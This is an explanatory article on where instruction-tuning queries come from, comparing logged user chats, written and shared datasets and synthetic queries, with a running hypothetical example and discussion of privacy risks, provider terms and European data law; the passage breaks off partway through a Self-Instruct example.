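# Real User Queries, Synthetic Queries and Privacy in Instruction Datasets

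## Instruction datasets and where their queries come from

An instruction dataset is a collection of requests paired with good answers, or with rankings of answers, that developers use to train a language model to follow requests. This training turns a model that mostly continues whatever text it receives into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. The requests (also called queries, prompts or instructions) can come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes, from people who write requests for pay or as volunteers, or from another model. People tell chatbots a good deal about their health, jobs and families, so training on chatbot users' requests creates a privacy problem, but a developer who avoids those requests may end up training a model for questions that users do not ask.

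### One request on its way through the pipeline

A hypothetical user types: "I'm Dorota Wilk, I do payroll at Pellworth Freight, and I've just found out I have epilepsy. Write to my manager and ask if I can stop driving between depots." The name, the employer and the illness are all personal information, meaning information that identifies a person or could be linked to one. Many papers use PII (personally identifiable information) only for information that identifies someone directly, such as names and phone numbers. Wilk's name is PII in that narrow sense but the epilepsy is not, although it is probably the fact Wilk would least like a stranger to read.

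At collection, the provider receives the text and technical details such as the IP address and browser version. Once the provider stores the text, it is a logged query. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. So far, the information that Wilk has epilepsy is available only to the company's systems and to employees with access to them. European law already imposes a duty at this stage. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that a company must inform people before it passes on their data (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). That duty applies even if a later reader could not work out who Wilk is.

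Storing a query exposes it to more people. According to *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), the company can use stored chats to target advertisements or sell them to data brokers, and hackers can steal them. These risks apply to any user data a company keeps, but chats differ from other user data in how much they contain. A stored query may also be kept with everything else from the same account, so someone may learn much more from forty requests than from one.

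Annotators, usually contractors, then read the queries and supply the answers or rankings that turn them into an instruction dataset. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked documents and real prompts to describe this work at OpenAI, where hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT users' conversations. A contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques generated replies. The contractor would not see Wilk's username, but sometimes sees a summary of the user's earlier conversations with the chatbot above the prompt, in some cases including where the user may live. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, which suggests that they did not expect a human reader.

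OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through its Privacy Filter, a redaction model that finds and masks personal information before anyone uses the text. OpenAI says the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references. It may mask "Dorota Wilk" and "Pellworth Freight", but it can hardly mask the epilepsy without spoiling the request, since the letter is about the epilepsy. Even without the names, a neighbour might well recognise a payroll clerk with epilepsy who drives between depots in a particular town.

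Other companies work in a similar way. According to Constantin, Anthropic uses human review for users who switch the setting on, after removing account identifiers, and Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. Smith (2025) reported the accounts of four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots. The workers said they had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that such unredacted data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar projects for other clients. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they leave little doubt that it does. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, believe they were the first to discuss annotation as a privacy risk in its own right. They add that keeping the finished dataset secret does not remove the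 risk, because the annotators have already read the queries.

### What training does with a query

Developers usually combine two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on queries paired with good answers and learns to produce similar answers. In training from human preferences, annotators first rank several answers to the same query (four to nine for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT), and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The developer then has the chatbot answer further queries and adjusts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This last step requires queries but no human-written answers or rankings. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports about 13,000 training queries for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for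 the last step. A developer who replaced every annotator with a model would still need a source of queries.

Training also creates the risk of memorisation, in which a model retains particular training examples and may later reproduce them. Some developers train the model only on the chatbot's half of each conversation. *Vicuna* (2023), a chatbot announcement by the university research group LMSYS, describes this approach. It would do little to protect Dorota Wilk, because the chatbot's half of the conversation is a letter that mentions epilepsy and has her name at the bottom.

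*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) measures how firmly a health detail can lodge in a model. The experiment uses 100 canaries, artificial records planted in the training data so that researchers can measure their later influence, and each canary names a medication. After training, the experimenters give the model the record up to the point where the medication comes, and use the model's probabilities to rank 6,301 candidate names. If the true name has rank *r*, its exposure in bits is

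$$E = \log_2(6301) - \log_2(r)$$

A medication name ranked first therefore scores about 12.6 bits, while random ranks would average about 1.4. After ordinary fine-tuning, mean exposure was 12.22 bits in Qwen3.5-4B-Base and 10.98 bits in gpt-oss-20b, and the planted medication ranked first for 86% and 73% of the canaries, respectively. Scrubbing PII before training left exposure about as high because the medication is not PII. The test assumes someone already has the rest of the record. A stranger chatting with the model about epilepsy probably wouldn't learn anything about Wilk, but a colleague who had seen the first lines of the letter might.

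The release of such a detail is called leakage, which means that information about a real person, drawn from private or training data, appears in a dataset or a model's output. Membership inference is more limited. It tests whether a given record was in the training data, typically by checking whether the model assigns the record a higher probability than it assigns to similar text from elsewhere. A positive result reveals little about Wilk if the training data came from all the users of a general chatbot, but it reveals the illness if the data came from an epilepsy charity's helpline.

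How many people can try any of this depends on what the developer releases. If a company keeps its model behind a website, any user who finds the right prompt can extract memorised text, but the company can still add filters or retrain the model. Once it publishes the model's weights, anyone with a suitable computer can probe them for as long as they like. Publishing the dataset exposes the queries themselves, whether or not any model has memorised them. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) released about a million ChatGPT conversations after running redaction software over them and replacing each IP address with a hash, a code that stays the same for the same address. They acknowledge that researchers could use the hashes and browser data to link one user's conversations. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), other researchers later told WildChat's creators about personal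 information still in the data, and the creators removed it. Anyone who had downloaded the earlier version could still have that information.

### Four sources of queries

Product logs contain requests from people who wanted the answer, but most are closed to outsiders. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, explain that commercial vendors have vast numbers of user queries but don't release them, partly because they are concerned about competitors, and that few other organisations can afford to host a chatbot popular enough to collect their own.

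Volunteers and paid writers can write queries specifically for a dataset. Experts wrote the 15,011 requests in Dolly, and some 13,500 people contributed to Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the builders of Natural Instructions took their queries from guidelines that earlier dataset builders had written for crowdworkers. Someone who writes requests for a dataset has little reason to mention a real illness and may never think to ask what Wilk asked.

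Public datasets of real chats contain conversations that users either donated or shared. Donors let a research group record their conversations in exchange for free use of a chatbot. Sharers publish a link to a chat so that other people can read it, and a third party collects the links. *sharetrawl*, a current dataset of this type, searches web archives, code repositories and social media for such links and opens each one in a browser. A person who posted a chat in a forum made it public, but it is a stretch to call that permission to train a model on it.

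The remaining source is a generator, a model that writes queries for a dataset. These queries are called synthetic. Developers start or steer a generator with seeds, which may be documents, descriptions or examples, including real people's requests. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) took its seeds from real conversations. It kept only the opening request of each, removed near-duplicates, scored the rest on seven criteria and used the 29,000 requests that met all seven. A query is therefore called synthetic because a model wrote its final wording, though it may still be based on a logged query.

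### History, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for training on product logs, though it began with paid writers. Customers of the older GPT-3 models seldom phrased their prompts as instructions, so OpenAI asked its labelers to write the first ones, some of them based on the use cases in waitlist applications. It had hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Once an early InstructGPT model existed, customers' prompts could supply most of the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* sets out the rules for choosing them:

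- Prompts came only from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, where a recurring notice told customers that OpenAI could train on their data. Customers who had built the models into their own products stayed out of it.
- OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and took at most 200 from any one user ID.
- All of a user's prompts went into the same split of the data, so nobody's text served for both training and testing.
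- OpenAI filtered the training split for PII, to keep the models from learning sensitive details about customers.

Two hundred prompts can still contain a great deal of information about one person. The filtering also exposed personally identifiable information to annotators because, as Yu and colleagues point out, OpenAI asked them to remove it, which required reading it.

Researchers without customers had to get queries another way. Self-Instruct (2022) had a model write new tasks from a handful of examples. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) used this method with an OpenAI model to produce 52,000 queries with answers, and LMSYS puts the cost of the data at $500. The OpenAI model had itself been instruction-tuned, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* warns that this kind of borrowing makes it harder to say where data comes from. If OpenAI trained that model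 the way it trained InstructGPT, Alpaca depends indirectly on customers' prompts.

Real ChatGPT conversations became public through ShareGPT, a browser extension that the developers Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston launched in December 2022. It turned a conversation into a web link, and people used it more than 4,500 times within days, according to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*. Its purpose was to share chats with other people, not to collect training data. By March 2023, LMSYS had gathered about 70,000 of these conversations to train Vicuna. LMSYS announced no plan to release them, but other copies circulated. The *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* describes about 90,000 conversations that someone scraped before ShareGPT closed the interface.

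The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat were collected with users' consent. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues offered free access to 25 models from April to August 2023 and recorded a million conversations. Users consented by accepting the site's terms of use. The researchers made their "best efforts" to remove conversations with PII but otherwise left the text raw, including unsafe content. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users had to accept an agreement on collection and sharing, then confirm in a second window that their data might be made public. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) works with a later version of WildChat that runs to July 2025, but uses only the part before September 2024 because later spikes in traffic don't look like conversation.

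The sizes below come from the comparison by Zhao and colleagues.

| Dataset | Who wrote the queries | How the queries got in | Conversations | Contributors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | A model | Generated for the dataset | 52,002 | None |
| Dolly | Experts | Written for the dataset | 15,011 | Not given |
| Open Assistant | Crowd contributors | Written for the dataset | 46,283 | 13,500 |
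| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users | Users published a link | 94,145 | Not given |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users of a free chat site | Users accepted terms of use | 1,000,000 | 210,479 IP addresses |
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | Users agreed in two steps | 1,039,785 | 204,736 IP addresses |

These releases also let outsiders study the privacy problem. Until then, they could only guess what companies' logs contained. Yu et al. and Mireshghallah et al. both found personal information in the public datasets that redaction had missed.

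### Three positions and four questions

One response is to keep training on real conversations, with the users' permission and after redaction. Another is to use synthetic queries instead. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) generated every scenario in its dataset so that the dataset could be published without leaking real users' information. Yu and colleagues propose generating synthetic queries from real ones under differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can change what a procedure is likely to output. They would give annotators and the chatbot in training only the synthetic queries.

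Four questions divide these positions:

- What do real conversations expose, and how much of it survives redaction?
- Does synthetic text repeat real people's information, whether from the seeds or from the generator's own training data?
- How far do synthetic queries differ from the ones that users send, and which users do they misrepresent?
- What can people establish about leakage and bias by reading samples of a dataset?

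## The case for training on real conversations

Most people who argue for training on users' conversations work for the companies that do it, and they make their case in help pages and privacy notices. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that their content makes its models more accurate, safer, more capable in general and better at solving the users' particular problems. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic says it expects users' chats to improve the coding, analysis and reasoning of its chatbot, Claude. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta says Europeans' questions will teach its models about European cultures, languages and history.

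From many real requests, a developer can learn what people want from a chatbot, how they phrase it and what they forget to mention. Dorota Wilk, the hypothetical payroll clerk with epilepsy, tells the chatbot who she is, what has happened and what she wants, instead of just asking for "a workplace accommodation letter". She doesn't say how formal the letter should be or whether her manager already knows. A paid writer could invent this request but would have to guess how Wilk would react to the letter. If she complains that it sounds like a threat to sue, the developer also learns where the model failed, from the one person who knew what the letter was for.

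Anthropic also expects real chats to improve safety by making its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. This is plausible, since it is hard to anticipate all the innocent requests that look dangerous. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) also mentions using chats to learn which model should handle which question. The companies give no figures for any of these gains in their notices.

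On privacy, the companies answer that users can refuse, that they remove or reduce identifiers before training, and that they leave out business customers' data by default. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company separates chats from the user's ID, such as an email address, and uses tools to filter or obfuscate sensitive data. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. OpenAI's 2023 form for refusing training, *User Content Opt Out Request*, included the sentence "We remove any personally identifiable information from data we intend to use", but the company now promises only to take steps to reduce personal information. The newer promise is easier to believe because OpenAI admits that its redaction model misses some identifiers.

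Excluding business data protects firms with trade secrets. It also means that Wilk's request would stay out of training by default if she typed it into a ChatGPT Business account that Pellworth Freight paid for, but could be used for training if she typed it into her personal account. The text is equally private in both cases, so the difference more likely exists because businesses negotiate contracts and can switch providers.

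### The terms in late 2026

The table covers personal accounts. The entries for OpenAI come mainly from its *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and those for Anthropic from its *Is my data used for model training?* and *How long do you store my data?*. Google's come from its privacy notice, except that BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* is the source for its setting being on by default. Meta's terms are more scattered, so its entries combine its own notices with Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) and a 2026 guide by Proton, which sells privacy software.

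| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | On for Free, Plus and Pro | Users choose at sign-up; the policy allows training unless they opt out | On | On |
| How to refuse | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone" | Switch off model improvement | Switch off "Keep activity" | File an objection, in some countries only |
| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years for training; 30 days for users who refuse | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for reviewed chats; 72 hours for users who refuse | Meta leaves deleted chats out of future training (2024) |
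| Human readers | Staff and contractors | Yes, for users who allow training | Staff and contractors read a subset | Yes (2023) |
| Still usable after refusal | Chats with feedback; some security sessions | Chats with feedback; chats flagged for safety | Feedback and the last 24 hours of chats | Other people's posts about the user |

The consequences of refusing training differ by provider. A ChatGPT user can switch off training and keep the chat history. Google combines the two in one setting, so a Gemini user who refuses training also stops saving new chats and, as Google warned in the May 2026 version of its notice, loses access to some connected apps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer a temporary or incognito mode and don't train models on chats held in it.

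Opting out protects future chats more than past ones. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations once a user opts out. Anthropic also stops using the user's stored chats in future training runs, but according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, those chats remain in runs that have already started and in finished models. Deletion has limits too. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Google keeps any Gemini chat that a human reviewer has read for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

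The feedback button is probably the easiest exception to trigger by accident. Suppose Wilk has opted out, finds the letter too stiff and clicks the thumbs-down. OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation, including the mention of epilepsy. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, without her user ID, and may train on it. Google collects the feedback, the last 24 hours of her chats and any files in those chats. All three companies disclose this in their help pages, but someone who clicks the thumbs-down to complain about a letter may not have those policies in mind.

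Opting out of training has other exceptions. OpenAI may use content from sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse even when the user has switched training off. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate setting for the user's working environment, which the main opt-out does not change. Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its safety systems to train models for its Safeguards team. It keeps chats flagged as violations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. People may also still read chats after a user opts out. OpenAI's staff and contractors may open a chat to investigate abuse, answer a support request or handle a legal matter, and Google still uses human reviewers to protect its services and the public.

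Meta gives its users the least control. Axios found in November 2024 that Meta let only people in Brazil and Europe opt out, and in June 2026 Proton still described the right to object as limited to some countries. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) told users that both people and software review their chats with its AI features.

### Anthropic's change of terms

Unlike its competitors, Anthropic promised in its *Privacy Policy* (2024) not to train on users' chats unless its safety systems flagged them, the user reported them, or the user explicitly opted in. On 28 August 2025 it announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans, and used a pop-up window to ask existing users whether it could train on their chats. It set a deadline of 28 September, later extended to 8 October, after which users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. For those who allowed training, Anthropic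 lengthened its retention period from 30 days to five years.

Anthropic described this as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are partly right. Users could not ignore the pop-up indefinitely, so nobody's data was used for training just because they had ignored it. But according to TechYes, a news site, the window had a large "Accept" button and a smaller training switch that was already on, so a user who clicked "Accept" without changing the switch agreed to training. Anthropic's help pages still refer to users who "choose to allow" training, while its July 2026 privacy policy, as reproduced by the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, permits it "unless you opt out".

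The new terms apply to new chats and to old ones that a user resumes. Anthropic counts the entire related conversation as training data, so if someone described an illness to Claude in 2024, under the old promise, asking one more question in that chat could bring the whole exchange under the new terms.

### What European law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis before it can do anything with personal data. The two relevant here are consent and legitimate interest. Consent must be a free, specific and informed choice that the person expresses by a clear action. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked does not count. Legitimate interest does not require the person's agreement, but the company must have a lawful purpose, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and show that the person's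 interests do not outweigh its own. The person can then object to the company's use of the data.

A setting that is on by default would not count as consent, and the companies mostly do not rely on consent for typed chats. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) cites legitimate interests as the legal basis for training on users' content. Google cites the same basis for using chats to improve its models, but relies on consent for audio and for recordings from Gemini's live mode, which it does not use by default. Google evidently considers it practical to ask first for some kinds of data. Anthropic lists both consent and legitimate interests in the policy text on ConductAtlas.

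The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, examined this reasoning in Opinion 28/2024. It accepted that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model, but only after a case-by-case assessment. The Board wants developers to consider whether a less intrusive method would serve the same purpose. It also asks whether people could reasonably expect the use, and holds that a privacy notice alone does not create that expectation. Giving people an easy way to refuse before training starts counts in the developer's favour.

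The legal argument for training on real conversations depends partly on whether less intrusive methods would work as well. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the company already generates synthetic prompts and that synthetic data may support "privacy-enhancing approaches" to development. OpenAI would find it harder to show that it needs real queries if synthetic ones trained a chatbot equally well, and easier if they did markedly worse. Anthropic's history slightly weakens the claim that real queries are necessary, because Claude competed with ChatGPT for years while Anthropic promised not to train on ordinary chats by default.

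Wilk's epilepsy raises a further difficulty because the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interest. A provider that relies on legitimate interest therefore has to keep health details out of the training data or qualify for one of the exceptions. Anthropic's filtering of sensitive data could help, but only to the extent that it catches those details.

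In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would make AI training easier to justify. Companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, but people would have an unconditional right to object to the use of their data. Leftover sensitive data could remain if removing it would take disproportionate effort. Anthropic's 2024 policy already cited legitimate interests for training on de-identified data.

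#### The duty to inform

A company with a legal basis for using people's data must still tell them what it does with the data. The leading case is the *EDPS v SRB* ruling of September 2025. After Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to submit comments. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, without having told the writers that Deloitte might receive them. The Court accepted that coded comments may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the writers. But it held that the Board's duty to inform the writers arose when it collected the comments and depended on what the Board knew, not on whether Deloitte could identify them.

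Chatbot annotation is a close parallel. Removing a username may change what the contractor's firm holds, but the provider must still tell users about the contractor beforehand. Constantin recounts that when reporters asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats, the company answered only after publication, by pointing to a help page. OpenAI's help pages now disclose that it may send portions of content to service providers for data annotation. Its Europe privacy policy lists the kinds of vendor that receive personal data, such as hosting, payment and web analytics firms, but does not mention annotation. The list is not exhaustive, and a regulator might accept the help page as sufficient. But a user who read only the policy would be unlikely to realize that a contractor might read their conversations.

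Italy's regulator was the strictest. In December 2024 it announced a EUR 15 million fine against OpenAI. Constantin reports that EUR 9 million was for processing data without an adequate legal basis, and that the regulator also ordered OpenAI to run six months of public information advertising on Italian television and radio. The regulator objected that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data before identifying a legal basis, which leaves open whether a legal basis could exist. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court, so the regulator's decision alone does not settle how the law applies to chats.

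### When text made from chats becomes anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment has to cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board expects evidence, such as tests of how well the model resists membership inference and attempts to extract training data.

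OpenAI says that its models do not store copies of the sentences they train on, and Anthropic says that its models do not store text like a database. Both statements can be true of a model that fails the Board's test. In the canary experiment described earlier, the models usually ranked the planted medication first, and nobody had to find a stored copy of the record.

The Board wrote its test for models, but the GDPR's definition of anonymous information also applies to a dataset of synthetic queries made from logged ones. Suppose a generator receives Wilk's request as a seed and writes one in which an unnamed payroll clerk at a haulage firm has just learned of an epilepsy diagnosis and wants to stop driving between depots. The name and employer are gone and a model wrote every word, but a colleague could still recognise Wilk. If so, the text is still personal data. A developer who wants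 to treat a synthetic dataset as anonymous would therefore have to show that identification is very unlikely. Either way, the developer would need a legal basis for feeding the real queries to the generator. If the output passes the test, the developer can store, share and train on it without the GDPR's restrictions.

Google warns in its notice that Gemini settings do not control the processing of chats "to create anonymised data to improve Google services". The notice does not mention synthetic queries, but if a company treated them as anonymised data under similar terms, it could make them from the chats of users who had switched training off.

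### What developers must disclose

California and the EU both require developers to publish information about their training data. Under Section 3111 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, developers who make generative AI systems available to Californians must post a summary of the datasets they used. Among other things, they must state whether the datasets include personal information or aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers from which the business has removed individual identities), and whether they used synthetic data generation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary, and the European Commission released a template for it in July 2025. The template has separate parts for user data and synthetic data, where providers state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model or with their other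 products, and which models generated any synthetic data.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. OpenAI lists public data, data from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It mentions its use of synthetic data in one sentence. It acknowledges that some of the data "may include personal information and aggregate consumer information", and points users to the opt-out. It says it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets for development in 2021. The 2021 date is hard to reconcile with GPT-3, released in 2020, unless it covers only the systems to which the law applies.

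Meta confirms that its training datasets may include aggregate consumer information and that it generates and uses synthetic data to build its AI systems.

These answers confirm that both companies use synthetic data and that OpenAI also uses information from its users, but they don't show how much of an instruction dataset comes from each source. Neither the California statute nor the EU template requires developers to say what seeds they gave their generators. A company that turned a million logged queries into a million synthetic ones could answer every question truthfully without making clear that the synthetic queries came from the logged ones.

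### Whether a default amounts to agreement

The providers' case relies heavily on permission, so it matters what users have agreed to. Informed agreement requires users to know that their conversations will be used for training and to do something that expresses acceptance. A ChatGPT user who never opens the settings neither knows about this use nor has done anything to accept it. WildChat used a stricter, two-step consent procedure and still collected a large dataset.

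The providers can answer that the settings are easy to find and explained in plain language, and that users can change their minds at any time. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* repeats in the summary for July 2026 that users control whether their conversations improve its models. There is also a statistical argument for having the setting on by default. If the data comes only from volunteers, it misses people who are busy, or who are wary because their problems are sensitive. WildChat may have this problem, since it attracted people who accepted publication in exchange for free access to GPT-4. But although this bias is a drawback of asking first, it doesn't mean that users who leave the setting on have consented.

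OpenAI and Google also warn users not to enter anything sensitive or confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see. The warning is fair, but it discourages the kind of request that makes real conversations useful, one that a paid writer might not think of. If Wilk followed the warning, she would either leave out the epilepsy and get a useless letter, or not ask at all.

A switch that is on by default gives users a right to refuse, which is worth having but is a poor substitute for agreement. OpenAI and Google's legal position in Europe reflects this, since they justify training on typed chats by their legitimate interests and not by users' consent. Anthropic requires users to make a selection, which comes closer to agreement than a default they may never notice. It would come closer still if the switch started off, or in neither position.

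### People who appear in someone else's chat

Permission is weakest for people whose information someone else types in. Suppose Wilk writes the letter herself, without a chatbot, and her manager pastes it into a personal ChatGPT account to ask how to reply. Wilk's name, job and illness are now in a logged query. The manager's settings apply to that query, even if Wilk has opted out of training on her own account or has never had one.

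The companies place much of the responsibility on the person typing. Google asks users to respect other people's rights and to upload only content they have permission to use. Anthropic's July 2026 policy, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, makes users responsible for having the necessary rights or permissions for what they enter. A manager who wants help with an awkward letter is unlikely to ask Wilk's permission first, and Wilk, unlike the manager, has not accepted any terms.

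In its form for objecting to AI training, Meta warns that it may still process information about people who object if, for example, they appear in a photo or caption that someone else has shared publicly. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's revised policy also covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user.

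European law does protect people in Wilk's position. A company that obtains someone's data from another person must normally inform the person concerned, but the GDPR makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A provider that receives a letter from "Dorota Wilk" and has no address for her could plausibly rely on that exception. She could also object, and OpenAI accepts objections from people whose information its models process. It asks them for details such as their name, relevant web addresses or examples of the model's output. This suits someone whose details are on a public website, but Wilk would have no web address to give and would first have to find out that her manager had used the letter. Anthropic has had a notice for people who do not use its products since its *Notice On Model Training* (2024), but it warns that rights over training data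 are limited and that acting on requests is complex.

Providers can best reply that their other safeguards don't depend on who typed the text. A filter that masks names should mask Wilk's in her manager's chat as well as in her own. Anthropic also says that it trains Claude not to disclose personal data it may have learned in training, particularly about people who are not public figures, and that the company doesn't use such data to contact people or build profiles of them. Separating a chat from its account does much less for Wilk, because the account was never hers and the letter still has her name on it. She would have to rely on the company's filters and the model's training.

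## The case for synthetic queries

If developers train a chatbot only on synthetic queries, the manager's chat that names Dorota Wilk never enters the dataset, so she doesn't have to rely on a filter to catch her name. Annotators can rank answers without reading customers' messages, and anyone who steals the dataset gets none of those messages. The provider may still store the chat, for instance to show the manager a chat history, so synthetic queries remove the risks of annotation and training but not those of storage. Many developers choose synthetic queries for other reasons, such as cost, and get the privacy benefit too.

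### Where developers name privacy

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) contains one of the plainest statements about privacy, though it concerns a test set rather than a training corpus. The paper introduces HumanTime-500, a benchmark of whether models can calculate with clock times and time zones. The researchers wanted 500 questions like the ones people ask at work about meetings, billing cut-offs and server logs. They had GPT-5 Pro invent the questions instead of taking them from real requests, support tickets or user logs, and they describe the model as a "privacy-preserving authoring tool". Three people then checked the questions and worked out the answers independently. The researchers accept that using model-written questions limits what the benchmark can show about real users' requests.

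In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also built a test of what an outsider could infer about someone from the records an AI agent leaves when it uses external tools such as maps. They needed to know the truth about each user to score the guesses, so they invented 1,000 users. They explain that privacy regulations, consent requirements and data-governance rules make real data of this kind hard to collect, share and reuse.

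Apple names privacy as a reason to keep its users' data out of training. In its technical report on the models behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features in its phones and computers, Apple (2025) writes: "We do not use our users' private personal data or user interactions". The company repeated the promise in its dataset summary of January 2026 and when it introduced its third generation of models later that year. That does not mean all of Apple's queries are synthetic. For supervised fine-tuning in 2025, the company combined synthetic data with examples written by people, and annotators typed the requests for training the model to use software tools. The 2026 announcement also lists purchased data and data from dedicated studies.

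Real users' emails can influence Apple's synthetic data. According to a statement that Wccftech quotes, devices whose owners have opted in compare synthetic messages with the owner's recent emails, without the emails leaving the device. Apple uses differential privacy to learn which synthetic messages are most often the closest match, and can use those messages to generate training data.

Google's part in the third generation is harder to assess. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple distilled the models from unspecified versions of Gemini, meaning it trained them to imitate Gemini's output. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google deploys to its customers. Both accounts can be true if Apple's models imitate a version that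 Google doesn't deploy to its customers. But Google trains on Gemini users' chats by default, and Apple's promise covers only Apple's own users.

UltraChat, a set of 1.5 million generated dialogues, looks like another privacy example but isn't one. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, stress that it "does not involve human queries". Their reasons are the diversity and quality of the data and the cost of having people write it. They don't avoid internet text either. For one part of the dataset they took 10,000 passages from C4, a collection of web pages, had ChatGPT write five instructions about each, and joined passage and instruction to make the user's opening message. That message therefore contains a stranger's web text word for word. (The figures for this part don't add up: 10,000 passages with five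 instructions each make 50,000 openings, not the 500,000 in the paper, so the number of passages may be larger.)

### Reasons other than privacy

Synthetic datasets are easier to publish. PrivacyAlign uses generated scenarios for this reason, and HumanTime-500 is available under an open licence. Synthetic data can also stand in for data that companies keep secret. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) complain in *Magpie* that Meta released the weights of Llama 3 Instruct but not its fine-tuning data. They generated four million queries with answers to give other researchers a comparable dataset.

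A new product has no user logs. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests agents that watch apps for changes over long periods, using ten purpose-built apps. The apps had no users, so models generated 100 fictional people and filled the apps with content for them. A company launching a new kind of assistant would have the same problem, as OpenAI did when it paid labelers to write the first prompts for InstructGPT.

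Developers can also generate queries for tasks that users rarely ask about. When the clocks go forward, one minute after 1:59 is 3:00, but few users will ask about that minute. Alongside HumanTime-500, the researchers wrote a program that produced 60,011 training questions about cases such as skipped hours, repeated hours and Nepal's offset of five hours and 45 minutes. Covering a task did not guarantee that models learned it in general. Three models fine-tuned on these questions correctly answered 75% to 87% of new questions from the same program, but only 37% to 45% of HumanTime-500. GPT-5-nano, which had no such training, scored 77% on the program's questions and 73% on HumanTime-500, so HumanTime-500 isn't simply much harder.

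Synthetic queries also cost little to generate. Xu and colleagues put the cost per thousand queries with answers at $0.12 for a small generator and $1.10 for a large one. At these prices, a million examples cost $120 or $1,100, which is less than many annotators earn in a week.

### Self-Instruct

The methods differ in what a developer gives the generator, which affects how real people's text can reach the dataset. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started *Self-Instruct* with 175 seed tasks that they and their labmates had written. One is a request for a breakfast without eggs that has protein and 700 to 1,000 calories. The following example uses their procedure, but the generated text is invented.

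1. **A new task.** A program draws eight tasks from the pool, lists them under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends with "Task 9:". After the first round, six of the eight are human-written and two come from the generator, for variety. The generator continues the list: "Write a letter asking a manager to change my duties because of a medical condition."

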